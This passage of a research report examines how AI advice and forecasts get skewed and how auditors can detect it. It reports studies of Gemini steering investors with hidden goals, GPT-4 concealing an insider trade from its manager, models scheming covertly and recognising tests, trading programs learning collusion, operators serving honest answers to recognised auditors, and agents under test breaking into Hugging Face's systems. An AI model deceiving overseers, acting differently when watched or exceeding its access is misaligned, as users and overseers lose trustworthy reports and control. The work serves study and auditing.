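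Participants who saw the quoted instructions learned which side the chatbot would take, how it would try to persuade them and that it would conceal its aim. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Because the notice contained all three facts, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The bank notice in the fund experiment contained none of them. It mentioned a financial interest but did not disclose that the chatbot was acting on it, or which fund it favored.

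The subject may matter too, because a participant who distrusts a chatbot on a policy issue can keep her original opinion, whereas an investor has to pick a fund. Neither experiment tested whether quoting the instructions would also halve the chatbot's influence on the choice of fund. If it did, about 49 percent of investors would choose correctly when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, up from 34 percent. But when it promoted the better fund, the share would fall from 87 to about 75 percent, because the quoted instructions would make people doubt good advice too.

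Such a notice also has to be true, and users, unlike the researchers, don't know what the chatbot was told and have to trust the operator's account. An operator that had trained a preference into the model, or amplified the model's neurons for a sponsor, might have no revealing instruction to quote. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Operators are unlikely to volunteer them, since participants who saw the instructions also supported stronger penalties against the campaign behind the chatbot.

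### Steering people between a safe fund and a risky one

Most investment choices have no single right answer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of the company's own Gemini 3 Pro model, tested one such choice. Its financial task had 3,309 participants in the UK, the US and India.

Participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a stable fund and a riskier one that might grow faster. Some then talked to Gemini for at least five turns, and it had hidden instructions to promote one of the funds. One version of the instructions also called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, while the other prohibited deceiving participants or inventing information. A control group instead read cards with arguments for one fund. Everyone then divided the money again and could stake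 a small real bonus on the result.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched most of the money to the promoted fund, after first favouring the other | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Already favoured the promoted fund, or neither, and moved at least half of the remaining money into it | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Staked bonus money on the final split | 52% | 60% | 62% |

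The manipulative tactics had a clear effect only in the second row. For the other two outcomes, the difference between the two versions of Gemini could be due to chance. The hidden goal accounted for most of the effect, so an operator would not need to write a prompt that looks manipulative. Participants also tended to agree (3.8 out of 5) that the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves.

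These results don't show that anyone made a worse investment. Moving into the risky fund might be right for someone with decades until retirement, even if a cautious saver might regret it. The cards were also one-sided, so the table compares a biased chatbot with biased reading material rather than with no advice. The effect also depended on the subject. In a similar task about health supplements, Gemini with only a hidden goal was no more persuasive than the cards, and it was less persuasive on one measure.

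### When people follow only part of the advice

Someone choosing between two funds has to accept or reject the chatbot's recommendation, but someone with a whole portfolio can follow it partly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide an imaginary pension among eleven products. Each employee then saw either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation, neither of which served a hidden interest, and could revise the portfolio.

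On average, the final portfolios reflected about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations. Most employees moved towards the advice, but a fifth changed nothing, and those who made changes went only about halfway. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation had no detectable effect.

If people respond to skewed advice in the same way, an adviser who recommends 10 percentage points too much cash would raise a client's cash by about 4 points, while a robo-adviser that trades automatically would raise it by the full 10. The employees received recommendations from models available in spring 2024 and could not question them, so a current chatbot that argues its case might move clients closer to its skewed recommendation.

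### Checking for dominated recommendations

Because the disclosure they tested had failed, Greubel and colleagues propose checking the recommendation itself. A firm should not recommend a product that never pays more than an available alternative with equivalent benefits, and sometimes pays less, unless the firm records a reason specific to the client. In their experiment, this check would have needed only the two funds' fees and the investor's contribution, and it would have caught every recommendation of the worse fund. A firm could run it automatically before the customer saw the chatbot's answer.

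The check would not have caught Schwab's cash allocation, because cash beats bonds in some years, nor would it have stopped Gemini from promoting the risky fund. An operator could also evade the check by having the expensive fund follow a slightly different index, because that fund would then sometimes beat the cheap one by luck.

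## When the gain goes to the system itself

In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the participant who played the bank could profit from the chatbot's bad advice. A program's output can also be skewed when nobody gets any money. A program usually has some measure of success, and it "gains" when its output raises that measure, even if it has no desires.

During training, the measure is the score the developer gives the program's outputs. The developer then adjusts the program's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A program may also have a goal written into its prompt, such as a profit target, or one it acquired in training that nobody intended.

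The operator chooses the score that the system is trained to raise, so a higher score usually benefits the operator too, as with a trading app trained on revenue. The system counts as a separate beneficiary only when its score rises in a way that neither the user nor the operator wanted. Accuracy is a useful example because it seems like an objective that could never conflict with the user's interest.

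### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. Some readers withdraw because of the forecast, so a higher number makes a run more likely. If the published forecast is *p*, the true probability is:

*chance of a run = 0.3 + 0.6 × p*

A *performative prediction* is one that changes the probability of the event it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such predictions for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a lender predicts that a customer may default and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear and sends so many drivers there that the road fills up.

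The honest forecast for the bank is 75 percent, because that is the only number that is still correct after readers react to it (0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75).

The newspaper scores its forecaster by squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. A lower loss is better. If the chance of a run were 75 percent whatever the newspaper printed, a forecast of 75 percent would have the lowest expected loss. Here it doesn't:

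| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.25 |
| 75% (honest) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 90% | 84% | 0.138 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The expected loss has two parts. Writing *q* for the true chance of a run:

*expected loss = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²*

The first part is uncertainty about the event, which is largest when the chance of a run is 50 percent. The second is the forecast's own error. The honest forecast has no error but a loss of 0.1875 from uncertainty. A forecast of 100 percent is wrong by 10 percentage points, which adds only 0.01, and the loss from uncertainty falls to 0.09 because a run is now almost certain, so the total loss is 0.10.

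The forecaster therefore gets its best score by overstating the risk, which makes a run 15 percentage points more likely than the honest forecast would. The depositors lose, and the newspaper presumably didn't want to help cause a bank run. A forecast of zero would be safest for the bank, but it gets the worst score.

Training could push the forecast to 100 percent without the model representing anything about banks or panic. In this example, every small increase in the forecast lowers the expected loss, so a developer who kept publishing forecasts and adjusting the model to reduce its losses would steadily raise the forecast. Training only on old records wouldn't raise it in this way, because the model's forecasts can't change old outcomes.

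### How large the distortion can be

Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Squared error is proper only for events that the forecast can't affect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast has no such effect, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

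In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied forecasts that can influence the outcomes they predict. They proved that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes gives a dishonest forecast the best score, even when only one honest forecast is possible. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds to forecasts, an honest forecast that is less than completely certain almost never gets the best score.

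Squared error rewards exaggeration. Let *a* be the forecast's influence, meaning that raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true chance by *a* points. If *a* is below one half, the best-scoring forecast satisfies this equation, unless it reaches 0 or 100 percent first:

*forecast − true chance = a × (forecast − 0.5)*

Forecasts above 50 percent are too high, and forecasts below 50 percent are too low. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the effect with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If the prediction's influence is 0.2 and the honest forecast is 75 percent heads, the best-scoring forecast is about 83 percent, while the real chance of heads is about 77 percent. With an influence of 0.5, the error can reach 25 percentage points.

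Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated about 950 random cases with five possible outcomes instead of two and found that errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. These were toy models, so the figures don't show how large the errors would be in real forecasting.

Their own bank-run example is more troubling than the one above because 10, 60 and 90 percent are all honest forecasts. If the newspaper prints 10 percent, readers stay calm and the chance of a run is 10 percent. If it prints 90 percent, they panic and the chance is 90 percent. Both forecasts have an expected squared-error loss of 0.09, so a predictor judged on that score has no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely. A forecast of 100 percent has a lower expected loss, 0.054, and makes a run about 95 percent likely.

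### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues constructed such rules for events with two outcomes, provided the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But these rules penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. They proved that any rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that no proper scoring rule can offer the guarantee for three or more outcomes.

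The developer can instead stop rewarding the model for its influence. After each round of forecasts, the developer treats the outcomes as fixed data, retrains the model to fit them, and publishes again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a cycle in which each new model changes the data that the next one learns from. In the first bank example, a forecast of 30 percent produces a 48 percent chance of a run. The next forecast is 48 percent, which raises the chance to 59 percent. The round after that raises it to 65 percent, and further rounds bring it closer to 75 percent.

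Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* when retraining no longer changes it. They proved that retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes don't respond too sharply to the model. If any of their conditions fails, retraining may never reach one. When probability forecasts are scored with a proper scoring rule, stable forecasts are honest, so Oesterheld and colleagues consider retraining safer than rewarding the score directly.

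An honest forecast can still do harm. In the retraining example, the chance of a run rose from 48 to 75 percent even though each new model only fitted the latest data. In the example with three honest forecasts, retraining ends at 10 percent if it starts below 60 and at 90 percent if it starts above 60, so the chance of a run depends on the first forecast the newspaper printed. A stable model can also predict badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest loss, once the model's own influence on outcomes is counted.

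Armstrong and O'Rorke, whose work Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, looked for ways to remove the influence altogether, such as having the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The newspaper could withhold some forecasts at random and score only those. If the chance of a run is 30 percent when no forecast is published, the best-scoring answer is 30 percent, but printing that number raises the chance to 48 percent. The forecast would help someone judging whether the bank is sound, but it would mislead a depositor who wants to know whether a run is coming.

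*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the mathematical model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market's forecasts also end up close to honest if each trader has little weight in the market, because no single trader can profit much by influencing the event. Even then, the market's published price could frighten depositors.

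Checking forecasts against outcomes would not expose the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning no practical calculation can tell them apart. A system with a good record may therefore have helped cause the events it predicted.

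### Trading programs that learned to hold back

A market price is also a kind of forecast, since people use it to estimate what an asset is worth. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes simulated trading programs that learned to leave prices less accurate than they would have been under competition, and earned more as a result.

In each round of the simulation, a new asset trades briefly and then pays out its true value, like an option on its last day. Four kinds of participant trade it:

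- Informed traders, two in the main experiments, know the true value.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- Some investors ignore the news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and random orders and sets the price.

The informed traders want to buy an undervalued asset, but their own buying raises the price. Suppose the average value is $100, both traders know that today's asset is worth $112, and each share they buy adds one cent to the price. Ignoring random orders, the model's formulas give these results:

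| What the two traders do | Shares bought by each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 |
| Hold back together, as a cartel would | 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 |
| One holds back and the other takes advantage | 300 and 450 | $107.50 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

When both hold back, the price is $6 below the true value instead of $4, and the people they trade with lose $3,600 instead of $3,200. But each trader could earn another $225 by buying more while the other holds back. Human cartels often collapse because of this temptation, and their members usually have to communicate to prevent that.

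Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of how much every order size will earn in every situation. A situation consists of the last round's price and true value, plus the current true value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

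*new estimate = 99% of the old estimate + 1% of (latest profit + 95% of the best estimate for the next situation)*

At first the programs choose orders at random. Over time they experiment less and more often choose the order with the highest estimate. They can't send each other messages, they have no information about who else is trading, and their code contains no instruction to cooperate.

### Price triggers and a shared mistake

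With little random trading and many investors who ignored the news, the programs earned roughly 10 percent more than they would have by competing, which was about 75 percent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. In the example above, each trader would earn about $1,750.

They did this with a *price-trigger strategy*. Each program placed small orders as long as the last price had moved only moderately. After a large price move, which could mean that another program had traded heavily, it placed large orders itself. In the example, a trader who took advantage of the other's small orders would gain $225 once. If both then competed for two rounds, that trader would lose $200 in each and end up $175 worse off.

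The programs arrived at this behavior by trial and error, without planning it. Large orders had looked profitable early on, when the other program was still trading at random. Once both placed large orders, profits fell. In occasional experiments, small orders then did better after moderate price moves, but large orders still did better after big ones. Each program learned this rule separately, and it worked as a threat to answer big price moves with large orders.

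The researchers tested this explanation by pushing the price with an unexpected outside order. A push equal to 0.25 percent of a typical order had no effect on average. Pushes of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent set off similar bursts of heavy trading in the next round, which weakened in the round after. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared. These results are strong evidence for the explanation, at least within the simulation.

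When there was a lot of random trading, the price no longer showed whether another program had cheated, so the threat stopped working. The programs still made more than competitive profits, this time because of a shared error in learning that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

Suppose random buying pushes the price $10 higher just after a program has decided to buy. An order for 400 shares then earns $4,000 less, while an order for 300 earns $3,000 less. After one very bad result, the program lowers its estimate for the large order and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky result makes the estimate too high, but the program then keeps repeating the order, and later results bring the estimate back down. This imbalance affects large orders most, so each program ends up avoiding them, and each earns more because the other does too.

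The two mechanisms respond differently to market conditions:

| | Price triggers | Shared learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appeared | Little random trading and many investors who ignore news | A lot of random trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| What kept orders small | Heavy trading after large price moves | Estimates that stayed too low after bad luck |
| Effect of more random trading | Lower extra profit | Higher extra profit |
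| Effect of more informed traders | Lower extra profit | Lower extra profit |
| Effect of giving future profits more weight | Higher extra profit | Little effect |

In both cases, higher extra profits came with less accurate prices and a less liquid market, where each order moves the price further.

### Whether this is collusion, and who gains

The columnist Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Under their definition, which is based on behaviour, traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing and each could gain in the short term by changing strategy at the others' expense. The researchers acknowledge that the learning error might not count as collusion under a stricter definition used in earlier research.

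Brown's point matters for the law because antitrust authorities look for communication or shared intent, and these programs leave no evidence of either. Goldstein told Rogelberg (2025), in *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, that the researchers wrote the code and know that nothing in it refers to collusion. But the people on the other side of the trades lose the same amount whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

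The experiment is also an imperfect example of a system gaining for itself. The programs raised their own score, but that score was trading profit, which in a real market would go to their owners. Citadel and FXCM deliberately deployed algorithms that traded against customers, whereas an owner of the experiment's programs could profit without choosing the strategy or knowing about it.

### From the simulation to a real market

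In a 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues described their study as a qualitative proof of concept. The 2025 version is a working paper that had not gone through peer review, and that July they were revising it for the *American Economic Review*.

The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on their strategies. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take about 3 to 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. This partly addresses the time problem, but a fund's simulator wouldn't normally include its rivals' actual programs, so the programs would still have to adapt to each other in the real market.

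Other algorithms learn much faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two competing sellers whose pricing programs used a more advanced form of reinforcement learning. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one price per minute. In 36 percent of the simulations, they had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. But the simulated market had no random demand or hidden information, which made learning easier than it would be on a stock exchange.

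In the 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues say that the learning error produces extra profits provided the programs are "equally naive", meaning that they have similar weaknesses. A firm with a better program could place the large orders that the others avoid and take some of their profit. Trading firms compete, so they have a strong reason to look for such openings, and this restraint would probably be fragile among firms that build their own software.

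It would be more durable if many firms used the same software. Dou and colleagues raised this possibility in a 2023 draft, comparing it to a cartel organised around a common supplier. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly warns that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may make the same errors. Shared errors may disrupt a market that could absorb many independent ones.

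In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong found that simulated market makers using a different learning method also settled on uncompetitive prices, with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices than competition would have allowed. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, giving the programs more information about past rounds strengthened the price-trigger strategy, so more capable programs would not necessarily compete harder.

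Evidence from real trading is much thinner. The 2024 draft reports that Gary Gensler of the SEC said there was evidence that high-frequency trading machines were starting to cooperate without human involvement, but it names no case. The 2023 draft cites research by Assad and others linking algorithms that set product prices to higher prices, but that research concerns sellers of goods, and the gain goes to those sellers.

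### GPT-4 and the merger tip

A language model can pursue a goal from its prompt without further training. In 2023 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested how far GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, would go to meet such a goal. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn describe the experiment in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*.

In a simulation, GPT-4 played a stock trader at an invented company. Messages pressed it for better results, and it then received a tip about an unannounced merger. Although the scenario made clear that management disapproved of insider trading, GPT-4 often traded on the tip. In its report to its manager, it attributed the trade to legitimate reasons, such as market conditions, and did not mention the tip.

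The skewed output here was the report, which a manager would use to decide whether to let the trade stand. The false explanation made the manager more likely to allow it. Nobody had told GPT-4 to lie, but the profit would have gone to the company, so the model gained only in the sense of getting closer to the goal in its prompt. It may also have imitated insider traders in its training texts, which wouldn't require any lasting goal of its own.

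The experiment shows that a model could conceal its reasons without being told to. It can't show how often a working trading assistant would do so, because the researchers chose the pressure, the tip and the manager's request.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) used the same scenario with a later model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which also concealed insider trades. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2024) tested six models on other tasks in which a hidden action would advance their assigned goal, and five took such an action in at least one task. OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception in more than 85 percent of follow-up questions.

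Training can reduce this behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a new training method had cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a range of tests. They cautioned that the model had also become more likely to recognise when it was being tested, which could explain part of the improvement. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems.

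### No documented case in a deployed predictor

None of these studies documents a deployed predictor that skewed its forecasts for its own gain, and no such case appears to be on the public record. The bank run is a mathematical example, the trading programs operated in a simulated market, and GPT-4's company was fictional. Perdomo and colleagues note that forecasts in ordinary use influence traffic, policing and share prices, but no one has shown that a system in use has learned to exploit that influence to improve its score.

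Such a case would be hard to find, though. FXCM's arrangement left a trail of payments, but a forecaster that improves its score by moving events receives nothing an investigator could trace. Its operator may never have considered that the forecasts affected the outcomes. Researchers who audit models for concealed goals usually work with models built for those audits.

An operator could look for such a case where events are frequent. For example, a company that publishes thousands of short-term share forecasts a day could withhold a random tenth of them. If shares forecast to rise went up more often when the forecast was published than when it was withheld, the forecasts were moving prices. The company would then have to check whether training had rewarded the model for this, by retraining it only on outcomes from the withheld group and seeing whether its forecasts became less extreme.

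## Why a small skew is hard to detect

An outside auditor usually has only the published forecasts and the outcomes. She can't withhold forecasts at random, as the company could, so she has to distinguish the skew from ordinary errors. If the skew is small, this can take more forecasts than the company publishes in years.

### How many forecasts an auditor needs

Traders measure small price differences in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. Suppose the share-price app's errors have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 200 basis points, or a dollar on a $50 share, and the owner adds a skew of 5 basis points, or 2.5 cents, in its own favour. If customers pay the whole skew on $1 billion of trades, the owner gains $500,000.

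The auditor averages the errors, counting each one as positive if it favoured the owner and negative if it didn't. For a fair predictor, this average should be close to zero. The number of forecasts she needs is:

*forecasts needed = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ skew)²*

Here the auditor needs (2.8 × 200 ÷ 5)², or 12,544, forecasts. With that many, chance alone typically moves the average by about 1.8 basis points. She reports a skew only if the average is at least 3.5 basis points from zero, which is 1.96 times that amount, so she wrongly reports a skew in a fair predictor 5 percent of the time. To catch a real skew 80 percent of the time, she needs it to be another 1.5 basis points (0.84 × 1.8) above this threshold. The 2.8 in the formula is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a version of this formula for comparing language models.

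Halving the skew quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect it. The ten-cent skew in the original share-price example is 20 basis points, and 784 forecasts would be enough to detect it.

An operator doesn't have to skew every forecast, just as Citadel's FastFill acted on only some orders. Suppose the app covers 500 shares a day but its owner wants to trade only 50 of them, and skews only those. If the auditor doesn't know which 50, she has to average all the forecasts, and the skew shrinks to half a basis point:

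| What the auditor faces | Forecasts she must collect | Time at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every forecast is skewed | 12,544 | 5 weeks |
| One in ten is skewed, and she can't tell which | About 1.25 million | 10 years |
| One in ten is skewed, and she knows the owner's positions | About 125,000, of which she tests 12,544 | 1 year |

The ten-year figure is optimistic because it depends on her knowing the direction of the skew. If the owner raised forecasts as often as it lowered them, the skews would cancel out in her average, and even a hundred years of forecasts would not reveal them.

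### Shares that move together and models that change

The formula assumes that the errors are independent. But shares tend to rise and fall together, so if the market drops unexpectedly, most of that day's forecasts will be too high. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of forecasts by:

*1 + (forecasts per day − 1) × correlation between their errors*

With 50 conflicted forecasts a day and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9. The 50 forecasts provide about as much information as 8.5 independent ones, so the audit takes almost six years instead of one.

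Corrections of this size are common. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI models that edit computer code, repeated each task 13 times. Depending on the model and the measure, the 13 runs gave about as much information as one to five independent runs. Miller found that the true uncertainty on a reading test with several questions per passage was three times the simple estimate, so the test would need about nine times as many questions to compensate.

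The auditor can recover most of the lost time if she knows the owner's positions. Each day, she subtracts the average error on the 450 shares the owner wasn't trading from the average error on the 50 it was trading. A market-wide surprise affects both groups and cancels out, so the audit again takes about a year in this example. The subtraction would also cancel a skew that affected all 500 shares, so it works only when the operator skews only some of them.

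A model may well change during the year an auditor needs to collect enough forecasts. If the operator replaces it every three months, she never collects enough from any one version. She could combine the versions, but if only half of them were skewed, the average skew would be half as large and she would need four times as many forecasts. Rankings and recommendations may also leave no public record. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, point out that content chosen by algorithms is hard to study because it keeps changing and soon disappears.

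### The missing benchmark

Even with unlimited data, outcomes show only how wrong the forecasts were, not what an unskewed predictor would have forecast. Suppose the auditor finds that forecasts for the shares the owner was selling were 5 basis points too high. The owner may prefer to sell shares that have just risen sharply, and an unskewed predictor might also overestimate those shares by 5 basis points, in which case the skew is zero. Or an unskewed predictor might underestimate them by 5, in which case the skew is 10.

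Advice may not even produce an outcome to check it against. If a chatbot recommends a hotel and the guest enjoys her stay, she still doesn't know whether the chatbot passed over a better one at the same price.

The firm that owns the share-price app does have a benchmark, its model's original forecast. If the firm keeps both that forecast and the one it displayed, an auditor who obtains them can measure the skew by subtracting one from the other.

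### Asking the same question twice

An auditor can create the benchmark with a paired test. She runs the predictor twice on the same share on the same day, once with the predictor's owner wanting to sell and once with the owner having no position. She compares the two forecasts with each other instead of with the next day's price, so the 200 basis points of market noise don't affect the result.

If the predictor always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair reveals the skew for that share. Some predictors, including most chatbots, vary their answers at random. If each forecast varies by 10 basis points, the difference between two forecasts varies by about 14.1. The auditor then needs (2.8 × 14.1 ÷ 5)², or about 63 pairs, compared with at least 12,544 forecasts without pairing.

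The same idea works for recommendations. Suppose an auditor puts 1,000 travel questions to a chatbot, once with a certain hotel as a sponsor and once without. It recommends the hotel 330 times with the sponsorship and 300 times without. If these came from two unrelated sets of questions, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. But she can also compare the answers question by question:

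| | Recommended without sponsorship | Not recommended without sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended with sponsorship | 285 | 45 |
| Not recommended with sponsorship | 15 | 655 |

The chatbot changed its answer on only 60 questions. If sponsorship made no difference, those changes should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 45 to 15 would happen less than once in a thousand tries. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of AI models that answer questions about videos, explains that the other 940 pairs don't help show which version does better. This is why two versions that rarely disagree are easier to tell apart.

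Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 164 programming problems. If researchers compared only the overall scores of two language models, the scores had to differ by 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers reduced this to 2 to 4 points.

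An auditor needs to ask a wide range of questions, not just repeat the same one. If the operator skews predictions for only one share in ten, an auditor who asks a thousand times about a single unaffected share will find nothing.

The number of pairs a test needs is also easy to miscalculate. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common shortcut that gives only half the right number (about 1,028 in its example). Miller's worked example errs in the other direction. It gives 969 questions instead of the 727 his values imply, because it subtracts too little for the correlation between the two models' scores.

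### When a paired test fails

The auditor has to be able to change the beneficiary's interest, and outsiders usually can't. Wu and colleagues could switch sponsors because they wrote the system prompt. A customer of a real travel website can reword her question, but she can't change the hidden prompt or the sponsors.

Personalisation also makes a skew harder to detect. If an auditor uses two accounts, she may get different answers because the accounts have different histories, and if she uses one, her first question may affect the answer to her second. She may also pose as the kind of customer who gets skewed advice less often. Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro recommended the expensive sponsored flight to richer customers 74 percent of the time and to poorer ones 27 percent. An auditor who posed only as a warehouse worker would have concluded that the model's recommendations usually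 serve the customer.

Finally, the predictor may behave differently during a test. An operator could recognise an auditor's account, or an unusual burst of nearly identical questions, and return honest answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who cheats in a similar way in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,500 small programs to sort inputs into two classes. When the auditor sent a query, the developer sometimes returned the program's genuine answer to a different query.

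The researchers then trained detectors to spot the substitutions and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors given only the answers scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries they used. Detectors that were also given the program's raw score and all its internal calculations averaged about 0.69. A developer can easily fake an answer, but faking several layers of calculations that all have to agree with the query is harder. The improvement is still modest, and the programs were far simpler than a commercial chatbot.

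### Where algorithm audits came from

Paired tests are older than the systems in this report. In the 1970s, economists at the US housing department developed "audit studies" to measure racial discrimination by landlords. In a later version, researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the replies.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying the method to internet platforms, with SABRE's flight rankings as their opening example. They described five designs:

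- In a *code audit*, researchers examine the algorithm itself.
- In a *noninvasive user audit*, they ask users what they saw, or collect it with the users' consent.
- In a *scraping audit*, a program sends repeated requests to the platform and records the results.
- In a *sock puppet audit*, programs pose as users, so researchers can give two of them identical profiles apart from one detail.
- In a *crowdsourced audit*, paid or volunteer testers do the same by hand.

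The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, later recommended a similar list to regulators. Its list also included audits through an API, which lets other programs interact with a platform.

Sandvig and colleagues considered the crowdsourced audit the most promising, partly for legal reasons. Platforms often ban automated requests, and one of the researchers had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under US computer-crime law as it stood in 2014. They expected less from code audits. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did, and people had to run data through it to find out.

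### What each kind of access allows

An auditor's choice of design depends mostly on what the operator lets her see:

| Access | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside queries | She can ask many questions and vary the customer's profile | She can't remove the operator's hidden interest |
| Users' donated data | She sees what real customers received, including personalised results | She didn't choose who saw what, so causes are uncertain |
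| The operator's records | She can match outputs with positions, payments and changes to the model | The records may be incomplete or wrong |
| The model's weights (its trained parameters) | She can rerun it under different conditions and examine its internal calculations | Her copy may differ from the one customers use |

Data donated by users has improved since 2014, when Sandvig and colleagues worried about users' faulty memories. Browser extensions, like the one Farronato and colleagues used on Amazon, can now record exactly what appears on a page, but it is still hard to tell why it appears. If poorer customers see more adverts for expensive loans, the platform may be targeting them, or they may be searching for loans more often. Sandvig and colleagues also expected people to be reluctant to share records about their health or finances, where bad advice can do the most damage.

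The operator's records help an auditor most when the skew depends on the operator's positions, because the auditor can use them to choose which forecasts to test. But records of the approved model can mislead the auditor if someone has changed the model in use, as happened at Two Sigma, where nobody properly reviewed change requests.

Extra forecasts can be more useful to an auditor than access to the weights. Goyal and colleagues also had detectors estimate the gap between a program's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was reasonably large, while more access to the program's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor checking whether forecasts were higher when the owner was selling also has to compare two averages, so extra forecasts and a list of the owner's positions would probably help her more than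 the weights.

The order was reversed for detectors of lies by four large language models. A detector that used 3,000 replies scored 0.90, on the same scale as before. One that used only 100 replies but had access to one layer of the model's internal calculations scored 0.92. But these detectors were trained on only one kind of lie, told by models instructed to deceive. With the most data and access, they averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on kinds that were not in their training data. A detector trained on chatbots that lie about facts might therefore miss a chatbot that leaves out a cheaper product.

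Operators decide how much access to give outside investigators, even after serious incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had agreed on seven questions in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Under these conditions, investigators looking for a skew could not have run a paired test.

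AI companies have reason to limit access, which can expose trade secrets and users' private data. One option is to place a few evaluators inside the company and give them extensive access. A larger number of outside auditors would be more independent but would see less.

### Searching for a concealed objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover an objective trained into a model. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

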